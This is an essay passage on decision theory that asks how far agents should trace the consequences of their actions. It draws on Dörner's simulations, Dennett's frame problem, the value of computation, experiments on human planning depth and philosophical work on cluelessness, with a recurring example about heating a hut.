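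Other people's responses can also make an action seem to have no effect. Suppose a second guest is staying in an identical hut on the other side of the neighbour's house, and smoke from either stove is enough to keep the neighbour coughing all night. Let q be the probability that the other guest lights their stove, and count the neighbour's coughing as −4 whoever causes it. Lighting the stove scores −0.4 whatever the other guest does, and using the heater scores 1.8 − 4q, so the heater is better only if q is below 0.55. A guest who is fairly sure that the other stove will be lit should therefore light their own, since their smoke will make no difference. If both guests reason this way, the neighbour coughs all night and each guest scores −0.4, although both would have scored 1.8 if they had used their heaters. Neither guest could have prevented the coughing alone.

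Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that an agent in this position should also ask whether its act belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In effect, this changes the baseline to one in which neither guest lights a stove. It gives the right verdict on the two guests together, but a guest who can't influence the other still has to decide what to do about a neighbour who will cough either way. If the guests think so much alike that either one's choice is strong evidence of the other's, they again face something like Newcomb's problem, and each should use the heater according to the evidential formula.

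### Running a town

The students with the fertilizers faced only two possible causes at a time. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied what people do when there are far more causes, many of them hidden, and the situation keeps changing. His lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (thinking and acting under uncertainty and complexity; Dörner, 1983) describes the method. His group put people in charge of simulated places, where they could ask questions and take any measures they liked, and a computer worked out the results of their decisions. The researchers recorded what the participants said as they worked.

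In the best-known simulation, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen, which owned a watch factory. They heard about problems ranging from youth unemployment to a swimming pool that needed new tiles. According to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a summary of the study, many ruined the town, leaving businesses bankrupt and people out of work, while others did well.

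Dörner compared the most and the least successful mayors and found that intelligence and education didn't explain the difference. The least successful mayors dealt with whichever problem stood out and dropped it when a more striking one appeared. They made fewer decisions, and those were mostly unrelated. The most successful mayors worked out what they wanted and supported each main measure with several others. To relieve a housing shortage, for instance, they might combine building with ways of paying for it. They asked no more questions than the rest at the start, and later they asked fewer but more detailed ones.

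Dörner's book *The Logic of Failure* (1989) describes another simulation, set in an invented African farming region called Tanaland. Twelve participants had almost unlimited power over the region for ten simulated years, with six sessions to gather information and make decisions. They typically improved medical care and the food supply, and things went well for some years. Then the population outgrew its food supply and there was a famine. The famine was a delayed end-effect because it resulted from the fall in deaths that the participants had wanted, and any other way of keeping those people alive would have left just as many to feed. Their actions also had ordinary side-effects. For example, killing the mice and monkeys that ate the crops deprived the leopards of prey, so they preyed on the cattle instead.

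The participants may have lacked the right causal beliefs, or they may have failed to weigh effects they knew about. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, quoted in *Thinking in Systems* (Meadows, 2015), thought that people use "side-effects" for both: "effects which I hadn't foreseen or don't want to think about". *notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a reader's summary of Dörner's book, likewise separates a wrong model of the situation from a forgotten goal. For example, someone who wants to stop insects eating the crops may also want the local ecosystem to survive, but forget that second goal because the ecosystem is currently fine.

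The leopard example seems to involve a missing belief, since a newcomer to Tanaland might not know what leopards there eat. Other participants knew about an effect and dismissed it. Dörner reports that some, on learning of a famine, replied that people would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. The famine in Tanaland fits neither description well. Everybody knows that people who survive go on eating, but the participants don't seem to have applied this belief to their own plans. The shoppers who forgot what else they could do with $300 made a similar mistake.

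These studies can't show how common each failure is. Dörner's comparison of extreme groups shows what accompanied poor performance, but not necessarily what caused it. The programmers also decided which effects the simulated world would have. Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, describe 24 kinds of error from later simulations and trace them to emotions and motives as well as thinking, but don't count how often each occurs. Simulations do have an advantage over studies of real disasters, where investigators start from a bad outcome and can easily find an effect that, in hindsight, somebody should have foreseen.

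Some separate evidence suggests that the participants' attention was at fault. In *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games*, Bakken (1989) studied people playing an investment game in which policies that worked well at first could do damage later. Those who did well talked about specific worries over the system's future state, while those who did badly were less likely to think about the future at all. More facts about the simulated economy might not have helped them much, because they weren't looking for later effects.

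## When to stop tracing consequences and act

An agent that looks for later effects has to stop at some point, and it can stop too soon or too late. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about robots that make both mistakes.

A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb that will soon go off. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew that, but hadn't worked out that the bomb would come along with the battery. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side-effects of its plans before acting. In the same room, it proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after it starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The next robot, R2D1, is designed to tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones and ignore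 the irrelevant ones. But it has to put each irrelevant effect on a list, so it sits outside the room "busily ignoring some thousands of implications" until the bomb goes off.

Like the STRIPS program, R1 assumed that an action changes only what its description mentions. The alternative is to write down everything that each action leaves alone. Moving a block, lifting it or handing it to someone doesn't change its colour, but painting it does. The artificial intelligence pioneers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called the difficulty of representing all this the *frame problem*. Dennett uses the name for the broader problem of how an agent that knows a great deal can find the few facts that matter in time to act on them.

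Better causal beliefs don't solve the broader problem. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Only the last of these matters, and R1D1 still has to find it among the others. The people who failed to foresee the famine in Dörner's simulated farming region were in a similar position.

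Rules about relevance don't help much either, at least for a program that works by deduction. Dennett cites AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's point that adding a premise to such a program lets it draw more conclusions, never fewer. If its designers add premises about what is relevant, it will still draw all the useless conclusions, and then also conclude that they are useless. The agent has to ignore most of what it knows without first checking whether each item is relevant.

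### Letting the aim direct the search

Dennett offers no solution, but the philosopher John Pollock, who also wrote planning programs, has a partial one. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock starts with programs that have no goals. Such a program lists every possible state of the world, gives each a value and works out the best action for each. If only 300 facts mattered, and each was either true or false, there would be 2^300 states, or about 10^90. That is about a trillion times Pollock's figure for the number of elementary particles in the universe, and he thinks far more than 300 facts can affect what an agent should do.

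Trying out plans at random would be no better, because there are too many of them and hardly any are useful. Pollock's agent therefore picks something it can change that would usually improve its situation, such as the temperature of the hut, and looks only for plans that would change it. It can presume that a plan likely to achieve this goal is worthwhile, unless the plan's drawbacks turn out to outweigh the value of the goal. It then evaluates the plan by all its effects. So even if an agent should weigh every effect it foresees, its aim still directs the search for plans.

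An agent can't check all of a plan's effects. Striking a match, to use Pollock's example in *Planning Agents*, displaces the air around the match, warms the atmosphere very slightly, adds a little to the light reaching Alpha Centauri and leaves one match fewer for later. People ignore nearly all of these effects, but nobody can safely leave them out of an action's description in advance. Feeding a cat, for example, makes it a little heavier, which matters only if the cat is sitting on a board that is about to give way.

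Pollock argues that an agent should reason about facts in order to answer questions that come up in its planning. R1D1 started from the action and deduced whatever followed. A person at the hut can instead start from the things they care about, such as the neighbour's air, and ask whether the stove would affect them. With twenty concerns and three possible plans, they have sixty questions to answer, which is a lot but not endless. The method still depends on having the right concerns in mind, and people can easily forget one, as the shoppers did when they overlooked what else they could do with $300.

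Planning backwards from an aim is also more likely to miss end-effects than side-effects. The person who wants a warm hut thinks of the stove, then the firewood, then the matches. They may notice what else each of these does, but they never think past the warm hut to the wasps that follow. An agent that plans this way therefore needs to look forward from the aim as a separate step. This needn't take long, because the agent has to do it only once, not for every heater.

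Limits on memory also help explain why agents value effects separately, even though the values don't always add up. Pollock supposes that a person cares about 150 simple facts. By his count, ranking every combination of them would take at least 2^300 entries. If the person instead stores a number for each simple fact and assumes that the numbers add up, about 300 entries are enough. They can record exceptions individually, such as a dish of vanilla ice cream being worth less straight after a dill pickle. At the hut, the case in which wasps drive the person out into the snow would need its own entry.

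An agent can rule out many consequences before it starts to deliberate. Dennett (2024), in *Cesta k inteligencii*, a Slovak translation of a talk he gave in 1984, sorts the features of an agent's world into four kinds: those it can take as fixed, those it can ignore, those it can track and those it can treat as random. The right division depends on how the agent lives. A bird that catches insects in flight has to track each one, while an anteater swallows ants by the batch and would waste effort tracking any one of them. Sorting features this way saves much thought, but Dennett warns that small changes an agent ignores can build up, like rounding errors in a long calculation. The soot from one evening's fire makes no visible difference to the neighbour's wall, so someone who counts it as zero every evening will not foresee how dirty the wall will be after a winter of fires.

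### What a further look is worth

Even a well-directed search could go on too long. Herbert Simon proposed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that an agent should stop at the first option that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide to accept any price above $15,000 without working out the highest price anyone would pay. The seller can raise the figure if good offers come in easily and lower it if none come. Simon soon named this way of choosing *satisficing*.

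A satisficer at the hut might accept any plan that keeps them warm, costs little and spares the neighbour. The electric heater meets these requirements, so they switch it on. Satisficing gives them a rule for when to stop looking for other options, but not for when to stop looking for effects of the option they have found. They may have accepted the heater only because they haven't thought of the wasps yet.

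The statistician I. J. Good gave a more general answer in *Twenty-Seven Principles of Rationality* (1971). An agent has *type I* rationality if it maximises expected utility as though thinking were free, and *type II* rationality if it also counts the cost of thinking. A type II agent can be fully rational without finding the best action, because that action might not have justified the extra thinking needed to find it. Good had shown in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that makes proper use of it, so only the cost of information can give such an agent a reason not to look for it.

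The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a method for deciding whether to carry on thinking. As Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, explain, it treats each piece of thinking as an action with its own benefits and costs. The value of a piece of thinking c is:

VOC(c) = E[EU_c(best action after c) − EU_c(best action before c)] − cost of c

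EU_c is the expected utility of an action according to the beliefs the agent will have after c. E[...] is the average over c's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If no result would change what the agent does, the two actions are always the same and the thinking has no benefit. R1D1's proof about the colour of the walls was correct but worthless in this sense.

The formula covers looking as well as thinking. Suppose the person at the hut has nothing with which to seal off a nest tonight, but could find out for certain whether there is one. If there is, the heater would score 6 − 14 = −8, so they would leave the hut cold and score 0. If there isn't, they would use the heater and score 6. Before they look, they can expect:

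0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2

Without looking, the best they can expect is the heater's 1.8 points, so looking is worth up to 2.4 points. The formula gives the same answer. Only finding a nest would change their choice, and that would save them 8 points, so the benefit is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points.

| Probability of a nest | Best score without looking | Expected score if they find out first | Most that looking is worth |
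|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.3 (heater) | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 (heater) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.43 | about 0 (either) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 (leave it cold) | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0 (leave it cold) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Looking is worth most when the person is torn between the options, and little when they are nearly sure. But being nearly sure isn't enough reason to skip looking if the effect is serious. If the wasps were ten times as bad, at −200, finding out whether there is a nest would be worth up to 5.7 points, even with a 0.05 probability of one.

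Real inspections usually take some effort and can be wrong. Suppose that listening at the wall for five minutes uses up 0.1 points and reveals a nest 60% of the time, with no false alarms. Listening then has a 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 chance of saving 8 points, an expected benefit of about 1.4. Taking off a board would show for certain whether there is a nest, but would use up 1.5 points. At the start, this would also be worth doing, because its expected benefit is 2.4. But if the person listens first and hears nothing, the probability of a nest falls to 0.12/0.82, or about 0.15, and the expected benefit of removing the board falls to about 1.2. They should then leave the board in place and switch on the heater, knowing that there is still about a 15% chance of wasps.

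Judging one step at a time can also make an agent stop too early. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability of a nest in one of two walls, with each wall equally likely to contain it, and the person loses 0.3 points for each wall they inspect. If they inspect the left wall and find it clear, the probability of a nest is still 0.67, so they should leave the heating off, as they should if they find a nest. Inspecting only the left wall therefore isn't worth 0.3 points, because it can't change their choice. But there is a 0.2 chance that both walls are clear, and then using the heater would gain 6 points. Being able to inspect both walls therefore gains 1.2 points on average, minus at most 0.6 for the inspections. Russell and Wefald's programs used the one-step calculation as an approximation because examining every possible sequence of computations would take far too long.

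### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of tracing consequences further also takes thought. If the person must first decide whether the estimate is worth making, that decision takes thought too, and so on without end.

The economist Barton Lipman gave a mathematical answer in *How to Decide How to Decide How to …* (1991). Roughly, he combines all the levels into one large choice among complete procedures, each of which covers which calculations to make, when to stop and what to do then. He gives conditions under which further levels add nothing new, so that the large choice is well defined. This shows that the idea of an agent that decides optimally how to decide can be coherent. But the result doesn't help the agent find the best procedure, and there are far more procedures to choose from than heaters.

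The regress starts only if a rational decision requires an earlier rational decision about how to make it. In *Deciding How to Decide* (1991), the philosopher Holly Smith argues, roughly, that this isn't required, and that it can be rational to use a suitable method without having used another method to choose it. Someone who always listens at the wall before heating an old hut may be doing the right thing even if they have never asked why they listen for five minutes and not ten.

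The stakes also tend to shrink at higher levels. In the example above, listening and then heating a quiet hut has an expected score of about 3.1, while taking off the board straight away scores 2.7. Choosing the worse inspection loses less than half a point, while heating a hut with a nest loses 8. Thinking for long about how to inspect would be a waste. The person can't be certain of that without doing the sums, but they can avoid the sums by following a habit that works well on average.

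Habits also have a drawback, because they help an agent stop at the right point only in the circumstances they suit. Dennett describes programs that store a set of typical situations and what to pay attention to in each. They do well in ordinary cases, but when something unusual happens they carry on regardless, like an insect repeating a fixed routine, until a designer adds a rule for that case. People rely on routines too, but can usually go back to thinking when a routine fails.

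Pollock (2003) goes further in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, arguing that agents shouldn't look for the best plan because "best" isn't well defined for plans outside toy examples. In the hut example, a plan to warm the hut is worth less than a plan to warm it and cook supper, which is worth less than a plan that also deals with tomorrow, and there is no obvious point at which to stop extending the plan. Pollock suggests that the agent should treat all of its current plans as one package and adopt a new plan if it improves the package. The agent can then act on the package at any time, and may improve it by thinking further.

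The agent can also leave some of the thinking until after it has started acting. Pollock points out that nobody plans where to put each foot before walking across a room, because they don't yet know whether the cat will run in front of them. In Dennett's view, people avoid painting themselves into corners partly because they have heard of others who did and partly because they keep checking as they go. Someone who turns the heater on low and listens may learn more about the wasps than by thinking for an hour. This works when an effect gives some warning and the agent can still stop it, so it wouldn't have helped R1, whose first sign of trouble would have been the explosion.

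### Leaving out detail without doing harm

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage contrasts the proverbs "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." The first matches his theory, in which an agent considers all the consequences of its options in every possible state of the world. Taken literally, it would require a person to choose a policy for their entire life at once, which Savage calls ridiculous. In practice, people follow the second by isolating a small part of the problem and treating it as if it were the whole problem.

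Savage calls the full problem the *grand world* and the simplified one a *small world*. In his example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price or go without a car. Each of these seems like a certain outcome in the small world but is a gamble in the grand world. How much the convertible is worth to Jones depends on whether he gets the long holiday in the sun he is hoping for, and he would regret buying either car if he suddenly needed the money.

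The simplification does no harm if each simplified outcome has the value that its hidden details give it on average, and if that average is the same whichever action the agent takes. In symbols, for every action a:

V(c) = Σ P_a(w | c) × U(w)

Here c is a simplified outcome, such as "the hut is warm", and w stands for the detailed outcomes it covers, such as "warm with wasps" and "warm without wasps". If the condition holds, each action has the same expected utility in the small world as in the grand world.

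The person at the hut can therefore forget about the nest if they value a warm hut at 4 instead of 10. The stove then scores 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4 and the heater scores 0.7 × 4 − 1 = 1.8, as before. This works because waking the wasps is an end-effect, and a warm hut is equally likely to wake them whichever heater warmed it. It wouldn't work for the smoke, which comes only from the stove. An agent can include the average value of an end-effect in the value of its aim, but has to track side-effects separately for each means. If the nest were next to the chimney, so that the stove was more likely to wake the wasps, no single value for a warm hut would be right for both heaters.

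An agent can also leave out a detail that changes every option's score by the same amount, as the wasps did when a roofer was going to wake them anyway. But the agent needs to know something about the detail to be sure of this. Savage admitted that he had no general rule for choosing small worlds and thought it was a matter of judgement and experience.

Recent evidence suggests that people decide what to consider while they plan, rather than before they begin. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which people planned a route through a grid of obstacles. In two of them, the obstacles stayed hidden until the person moved the mouse over them, which showed what each person thought worth knowing. One theory is that people first settle on the simplified map that best balances accuracy against effort, and the other is that they start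 imagining a route and look up details only as they need them. The second theory better predicted which obstacles people would look at, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments, against 0.65 and 0.74 for the first. If people plan like this in general, they don't have to solve the hard problem of finding the best simplification, but they will also tend to overlook whatever lies off the route they are imagining, including many side-effects.

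### How far people look ahead

Psychologists usually study foresight in games, because they can calculate what every move leads to. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers had to plan two to eight moves to end up with as much as possible. Eight moves allowed 2^8 = 256 possible sequences. Some moves brought a large loss but could lead to a gain of 140. For one group the large loss was 140, and there was always an equally good route that avoided it. For the other two groups the loss was 100 or 70, so avoiding it could cost them money.

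People in all three groups tended to stop thinking about a sequence once it contained the large loss. In the statistical model that fitted their choices best, 40 of the 46 were more likely to stop there than after other moves. They were no less likely to stop there when it cost them money. They also gave a loss about 1.4 times as much weight as a gain of the same size, but this didn't explain the tendency to stop. Most could accept the large loss in a short sequence with an obvious gain after it, but missed the same opportunity when it came later in a longer one. At the hut, a person who does this might drop the idea of heating as soon as they picture the wasps, and never consider the pipes that heating would have saved.

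Another game let researchers see how people planned. Players moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web, where each spot was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. They could click on spots to see their values before moving, but each click made them wait three seconds. The researchers calculated the best way to decide where to click and when to stop. On average, the 95 players scored 0.92 points less than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random.

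The players also adapted to where the important consequences were. In a second version, with 298 players, the large gains and losses came at the start of each path for some people and at the end for others. Those who knew they came at the end kept clicking down a path, past small losses, until they uncovered the large gain or loss. When a third version let players click anywhere, those who knew this usually looked at the end first. When the large values could be anywhere, players mostly started with the nearest points, although the calculation gave no reason to prefer them. People seem able to look at distant effects first when they have learned that these matter most, and otherwise seem to start with what is close. But the players had an advantage over most decision-makers, because they practised the same task many times and saw their results at once.

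The spider game also tested the one-step rule that failed in the two-walls example. A program that treated every click as if it were the last scored lower than the best method and predicted the players' behavior poorly.

People look further ahead as they gain experience. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) finds that a model that looks one move ahead describes people playing an unfamiliar game slightly better than one that looks three moves ahead. The difference mostly disappears towards the end of a game. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues followed 30 people through five sessions of a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They estimated from the players' moves that people planned about a quarter of a move further ahead with each session. They found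 the same but weaker trend in 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on their phones.

The players in the laboratory gained about 90 points on a rating scale like the one used in chess. van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these to planning further ahead and 46 to overlooking fewer features of the board. When they gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time planned further ahead but played no better, possibly because they also overlooked more. This suggests that paying closer attention to the next step may be as useful for catching side-effects as thinking about later ones.

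This study estimated that players planned 4 to 6 moves ahead, which is more than they said they planned and more than earlier research had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking the figure literally, because their model often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates. Estimated depth increases with practice in both versions, so that finding is more reliable than the figure itself.

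Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, tested whether people match the depth of their plans to the problem. In 90 puzzles, players had 60 seconds to draw a path that collected every gem on a grid without crossing the same point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared each player's path, up to the point where the player first turned back, with the paths of eight programs, each of which planned a different number of gems ahead, from one to eight. In each group of puzzles, the program that planned just far enough was most often the best match for the players. The players also favored points with many connections over shorter routes, which may have helped them avoid dead ends. An agent that can't see all the consequences of an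 action can protect itself by keeping its options open like this.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. The analysis covers only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 of the puzzles, and people who persist with puzzles may be unusually good at them. Eluchans and colleagues also don't know how players judged, before solving a puzzle, how far ahead they needed to plan. The players may have gauged the difficulty from the layout, or started with a short plan and extended it until it worked.

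Outside the laboratory, people also seem to think for longer when it helps more. Russek and colleagues examined more than 12 million online chess games. They estimated the benefit of thinking in each position by comparing the moves a chess program chose when it looked one move ahead and 15 moves ahead. Players spent longer on positions where looking further ahead made a bigger difference, and strong players did this more than weak ones. The same may be true of driving. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) reports that in two simulated road tasks, a program whose foresight varied with the situation imitated people better than one with unlimited foresight. However, on the motorway task, the variation in foresight was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the program.

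Language models can reason at length without the reasoning affecting what they do. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the sequences of moves that models wrote out in their reasoning while playing a game. The reasoning looked like an expert's deep search, but a shallow evaluation accounted for the moves the models made. The paper suggests that this happens because models face little penalty for extra thinking, so nothing pushes them to cut thoughts that make no difference. By Russell and Wefald's formula, such thinking has no value even when it is correct. The evidence comes from only one game, but it is a reason not to assume that a consequence affected a model's choice just because it appears in the model's reasoning.

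### How far people should look

Such experiments can help establish how far ahead an agent ought to look by showing which standards are realistic. A rule that required people to trace eight steps of consequences before every purchase would be useless if most of them lose track after three. The experiments also show that foresight improves with practice, so an agent that often makes a certain kind of decision can reasonably expect more of itself than a beginner can.

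The spider game is good evidence that people looked in the right places, but weaker evidence that they looked for the right length of time. The researchers used each player's clicks to estimate how burdensome that player found looking, so someone who looked very little would appear to find it very burdensome and could still count as nearly optimal.

The games also left out much of what makes tracing consequences difficult. The designers had already decided what could happen, and every consequence was a gain or loss of points for the player. A chess player who looks six moves ahead doesn't have to consider whether a move will harm someone outside the game. Some effects would also escape any search, however many steps ahead it looked.

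Most importantly, the value of looking depends on how much the agent cares about what they might find. Suppose the wasps would get into the neighbour's bedroom and leave the person at the hut alone. If the person minds this as much as being stung themselves (−20), looking for the nest is still worth up to 2.4 points. If they mind it only a tenth as much (−2), the heater scores at least 4.6 even if there is certainly a nest. Nothing they could discover would change their choice, so by the formula they have no reason to look.

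An instrumentalist has to accept this result. Bentham and Sidgwick would say that the person put the wrong number into the formula and should have looked. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's doctor, who was too lazy to read a drug's warning, may have been in the same position. If the doctor cared more about a free evening than about the patient, not reading it could have been the best choice by the doctor's own values, but the patient would still have had good reason to complain.

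## Whether distant and unforeseeable consequences should count

An agent will fail to foresee most of what its action leads to, however long it searches. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, imagines someone who pauses on the way home to help an old woman across a road. Both of them then reach every place at a slightly different time for the rest of the day, and so do the people they hold up. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do happens partly because somebody stopped to help. Even a trivial act, such as going out to buy matches, could have effects just as large.

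James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) uses such cases to argue against consequentialism, the view that an action's consequences alone determine whether it is right. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out the steps. Actions that change who is born usually have massive effects that nobody can trace. Many of the most important actions change who is born directly, and a very large number of trivial ones do so indirectly. The effects an agent can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean". This leaves the agent in what philosophers call *cluelessness*, unable to say whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's. Greaves points out that this is not just a problem for consequentialists, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

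### Fading and cancelling

An older answer is that effects die away. G. E. Moore suggested in *Principia Ethica* that after enough time an action makes only trifling differences, spread over a wide area. In 1973 J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond. The child who would not have existed without the delay is a counterexample. A person's actions over a lifetime usually matter more than one safe crossing of a road, and the number of people whose existence depends on the delay grows with each generation.

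Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that most of an action's remote good and bad effects cancel out, but what is left over grows with the square root of their number. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each effect adds or subtracts one point. What is left over is on average about 8 points after 100 effects and about 80 points after 10,000. If the old woman's safe crossing is worth one point, the leftover effects will almost certainly outweigh it. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one action will turn out better than another.

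An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need such confidence. Let v be the value of some remote event, such as a murderous dictator in the next century, and let q be the probability that helping the old woman leads to it while walking on doesn't. There is an equally good story in which walking on leads to the dictator and helping doesn't, so that also has probability q. The event's contribution to the difference between the two actions is:

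q × v − q × v = 0

This is true no matter how terrible the dictator is. The unknown effects will probably be larger than the known ones, but they don't change which action has the higher expected utility.

Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on the *principle of indifference*, under which an agent should give two possibilities equal probability if they have no more evidence for one than for the other. The principle leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf, you could divide the possibilities into red and not red and give red a probability of 1/2, or you could list ten colours and give red 1/10.

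Greaves accepts that the principle can't hold without restrictions, but thinks some restricted version must be true. Nearly everyone would give heads a probability of 1/2 when a stranger tosses a coin, and medical statisticians rely on similar assumptions before they have any data. Greaves admits that nobody knows exactly how to state the restriction. But the old woman's case is a good candidate for the restricted principle, because the two stories differ only in which action comes first in the chain, while "red" and "not red" have no similar feature that makes them a natural pair.

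### Reasons on both sides

In other cases the agent has some evidence about the remote effects, but the evidence points both ways. Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out bed nets. Charity evaluators recommend it largely because nets save young children's lives. The children who survive, and the children they go on to have, also make the population larger, although parents may have fewer children when child mortality falls. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The effects of a larger population on other people could easily be greater than the benefit to the children saved.

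Greaves calls this *complex* cluelessness. The agent has reasons to expect one action's remote effects to be better and different reasons to expect them to be worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. In *simple* cluelessness, as with the old woman, every story has an exact counterpart, so they cancel. The arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation don't match in this way, so an agent can't assume they balance just because it can't tell which is stronger. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that this distinction works and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

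If the donor's aim is to save children, the growth in population is an end-effect. Vaccines that saved the same children would have the same effect, so the donor can't avoid the uncertainty by choosing another method. Greaves also mentions a worry that outside funding makes governments less likely to provide good health care themselves. That would be a side-effect, and a donor might avoid it by supporting the government's own clinics.

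### When the probability is only a range

So far, the probability of a nest in the hut has been definite. Suppose instead that the person has heard an ambiguous buzzing and can say only that the probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The expected utility of using the heater, 6 − 14p, then lies between 3.2 and −2.4. Leaving the hut cold still has an expected utility of 0, so the person can't tell which is better.

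They could take the middle of the range, a probability of 0.4. The heater then scores 0.4, so they should use it. But they could just as well describe the same range in odds, from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 2. The middle of that range is a probability of about 0.47, at which the heater scores −0.5, so they should leave it off. The choice between these midpoints is arbitrary, much like the choice of how to divide up the colours of the book.

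Some philosophers therefore represent the person's belief by the whole set of probabilities in the range. Greaves considers three rules for choosing with such a set:

- *Liberal:* an action is permissible unless some alternative scores higher on every probability in the set.
- *Restrictive:* an action is permissible only if no alternative scores higher on any probability in the set.
- *Supervaluational:* an action is definitely permissible if it is best on every probability, definitely impermissible if it is best on none, and otherwise it is indeterminate whether the agent may do it.

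| | Wood stove | Electric heater | Leave the hut cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.4 to −5.8 | 3.2 to −2.4 | 0 |
| Liberal rule | not permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Restrictive rule | not permissible | not permissible | not permissible |
| Supervaluational rule | not permissible | indeterminate | indeterminate |

All three rules exclude the stove, because the heater beats it by 1 + 4p points whatever p is. So some options can still be compared even when the range of probabilities is wide.

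If the heater and the cold hut were tied, any small improvement to the heater would settle the matter. But even if the electricity were free, the heater would score between −1.4 and 4.2, and the person still couldn't say whether to use it, so the two are not tied. Greaves thinks this is part of what makes cluelessness uncomfortable. A donkey between two equally good piles of hay can pick either one, but a donor who can't tell whether a gift will help or harm the world feels that something is unresolved. Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best captures this feeling, but allows that a more orthodox view may be right, on which each agent should settle on one probability and act on it.

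A common objection to the liberal rule is that an agent following it could pay a fee and gain nothing. Suppose the person has booked the heater. They may cancel and plan for a cold night, since neither option is better. They may then rebook the heater for a fee worth 1 point, since a heater that scores between 2.2 and −3.4 isn't worse than a cold night either. They end up with the same booking but are one point worse off. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) answer with Wlodek Rabinowicz's method of *wise choice*. Before starting, the agent discards any plan with a worse result than another plan it could carry out. Keeping the first booking is clearly better than cancelling and paying to rebook, so the agent discards the plan to cancel and rebook. It may still keep the heater or stay cold. The method requires the agent to remember which options it had earlier,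 but that seems a minor drawback.

Unlike the donor, the person at the hut can open the wall and check for a nest. Checking is worth at least 1.6 points at every probability of a nest between 0.2 and 0.6. They should check if doing so loses them less than that, even though they can't say whether to heat the hut if they don't check.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

To give a nest even a range of probabilities, the person has to have thought of wasps. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that an agent trying to do the most good for everyone has a more serious problem, because it hasn't thought of many of the outcomes that matter most. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends expected value to such cases. The agent lists the possibilities it has thought of and adds a *catch-all* for everything else.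 Each entry is vague, so the agent considers more specific versions of it and gives each version a value. It then considers every reasonable way of distributing probability over these versions. One such distribution might give two versions of the same outcome probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another might reverse them. For each distribution P, an action a has the expected value:

EV_P(a) = Σ P(f | a) × V(f)

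Here f is a specific version of an outcome and V(f) is its value. One action is better than another only if it scores higher on every reasonable P. An agent that finds neither action better should treat the two as incomparable, unless their scores are equal on every P.

In the hut example, suppose again that the probability of a nest is 0.3, which gives the heater 1.8 points. Suppose also that there is a 0.05 probability that heating the hut will do something the person hasn't thought of. They know roughly what can go wrong in old buildings, so they might put the average value of such surprises between −10 and +5. The heater then scores between 1.3 and 2.05, and they should use it. But if they counted the good of everyone who will ever live, and could put the average only between −1,000 and +1,000, the heater would score between −48.2 and 51.8. They then couldn't tell whether it was better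 or worse than a cold night.

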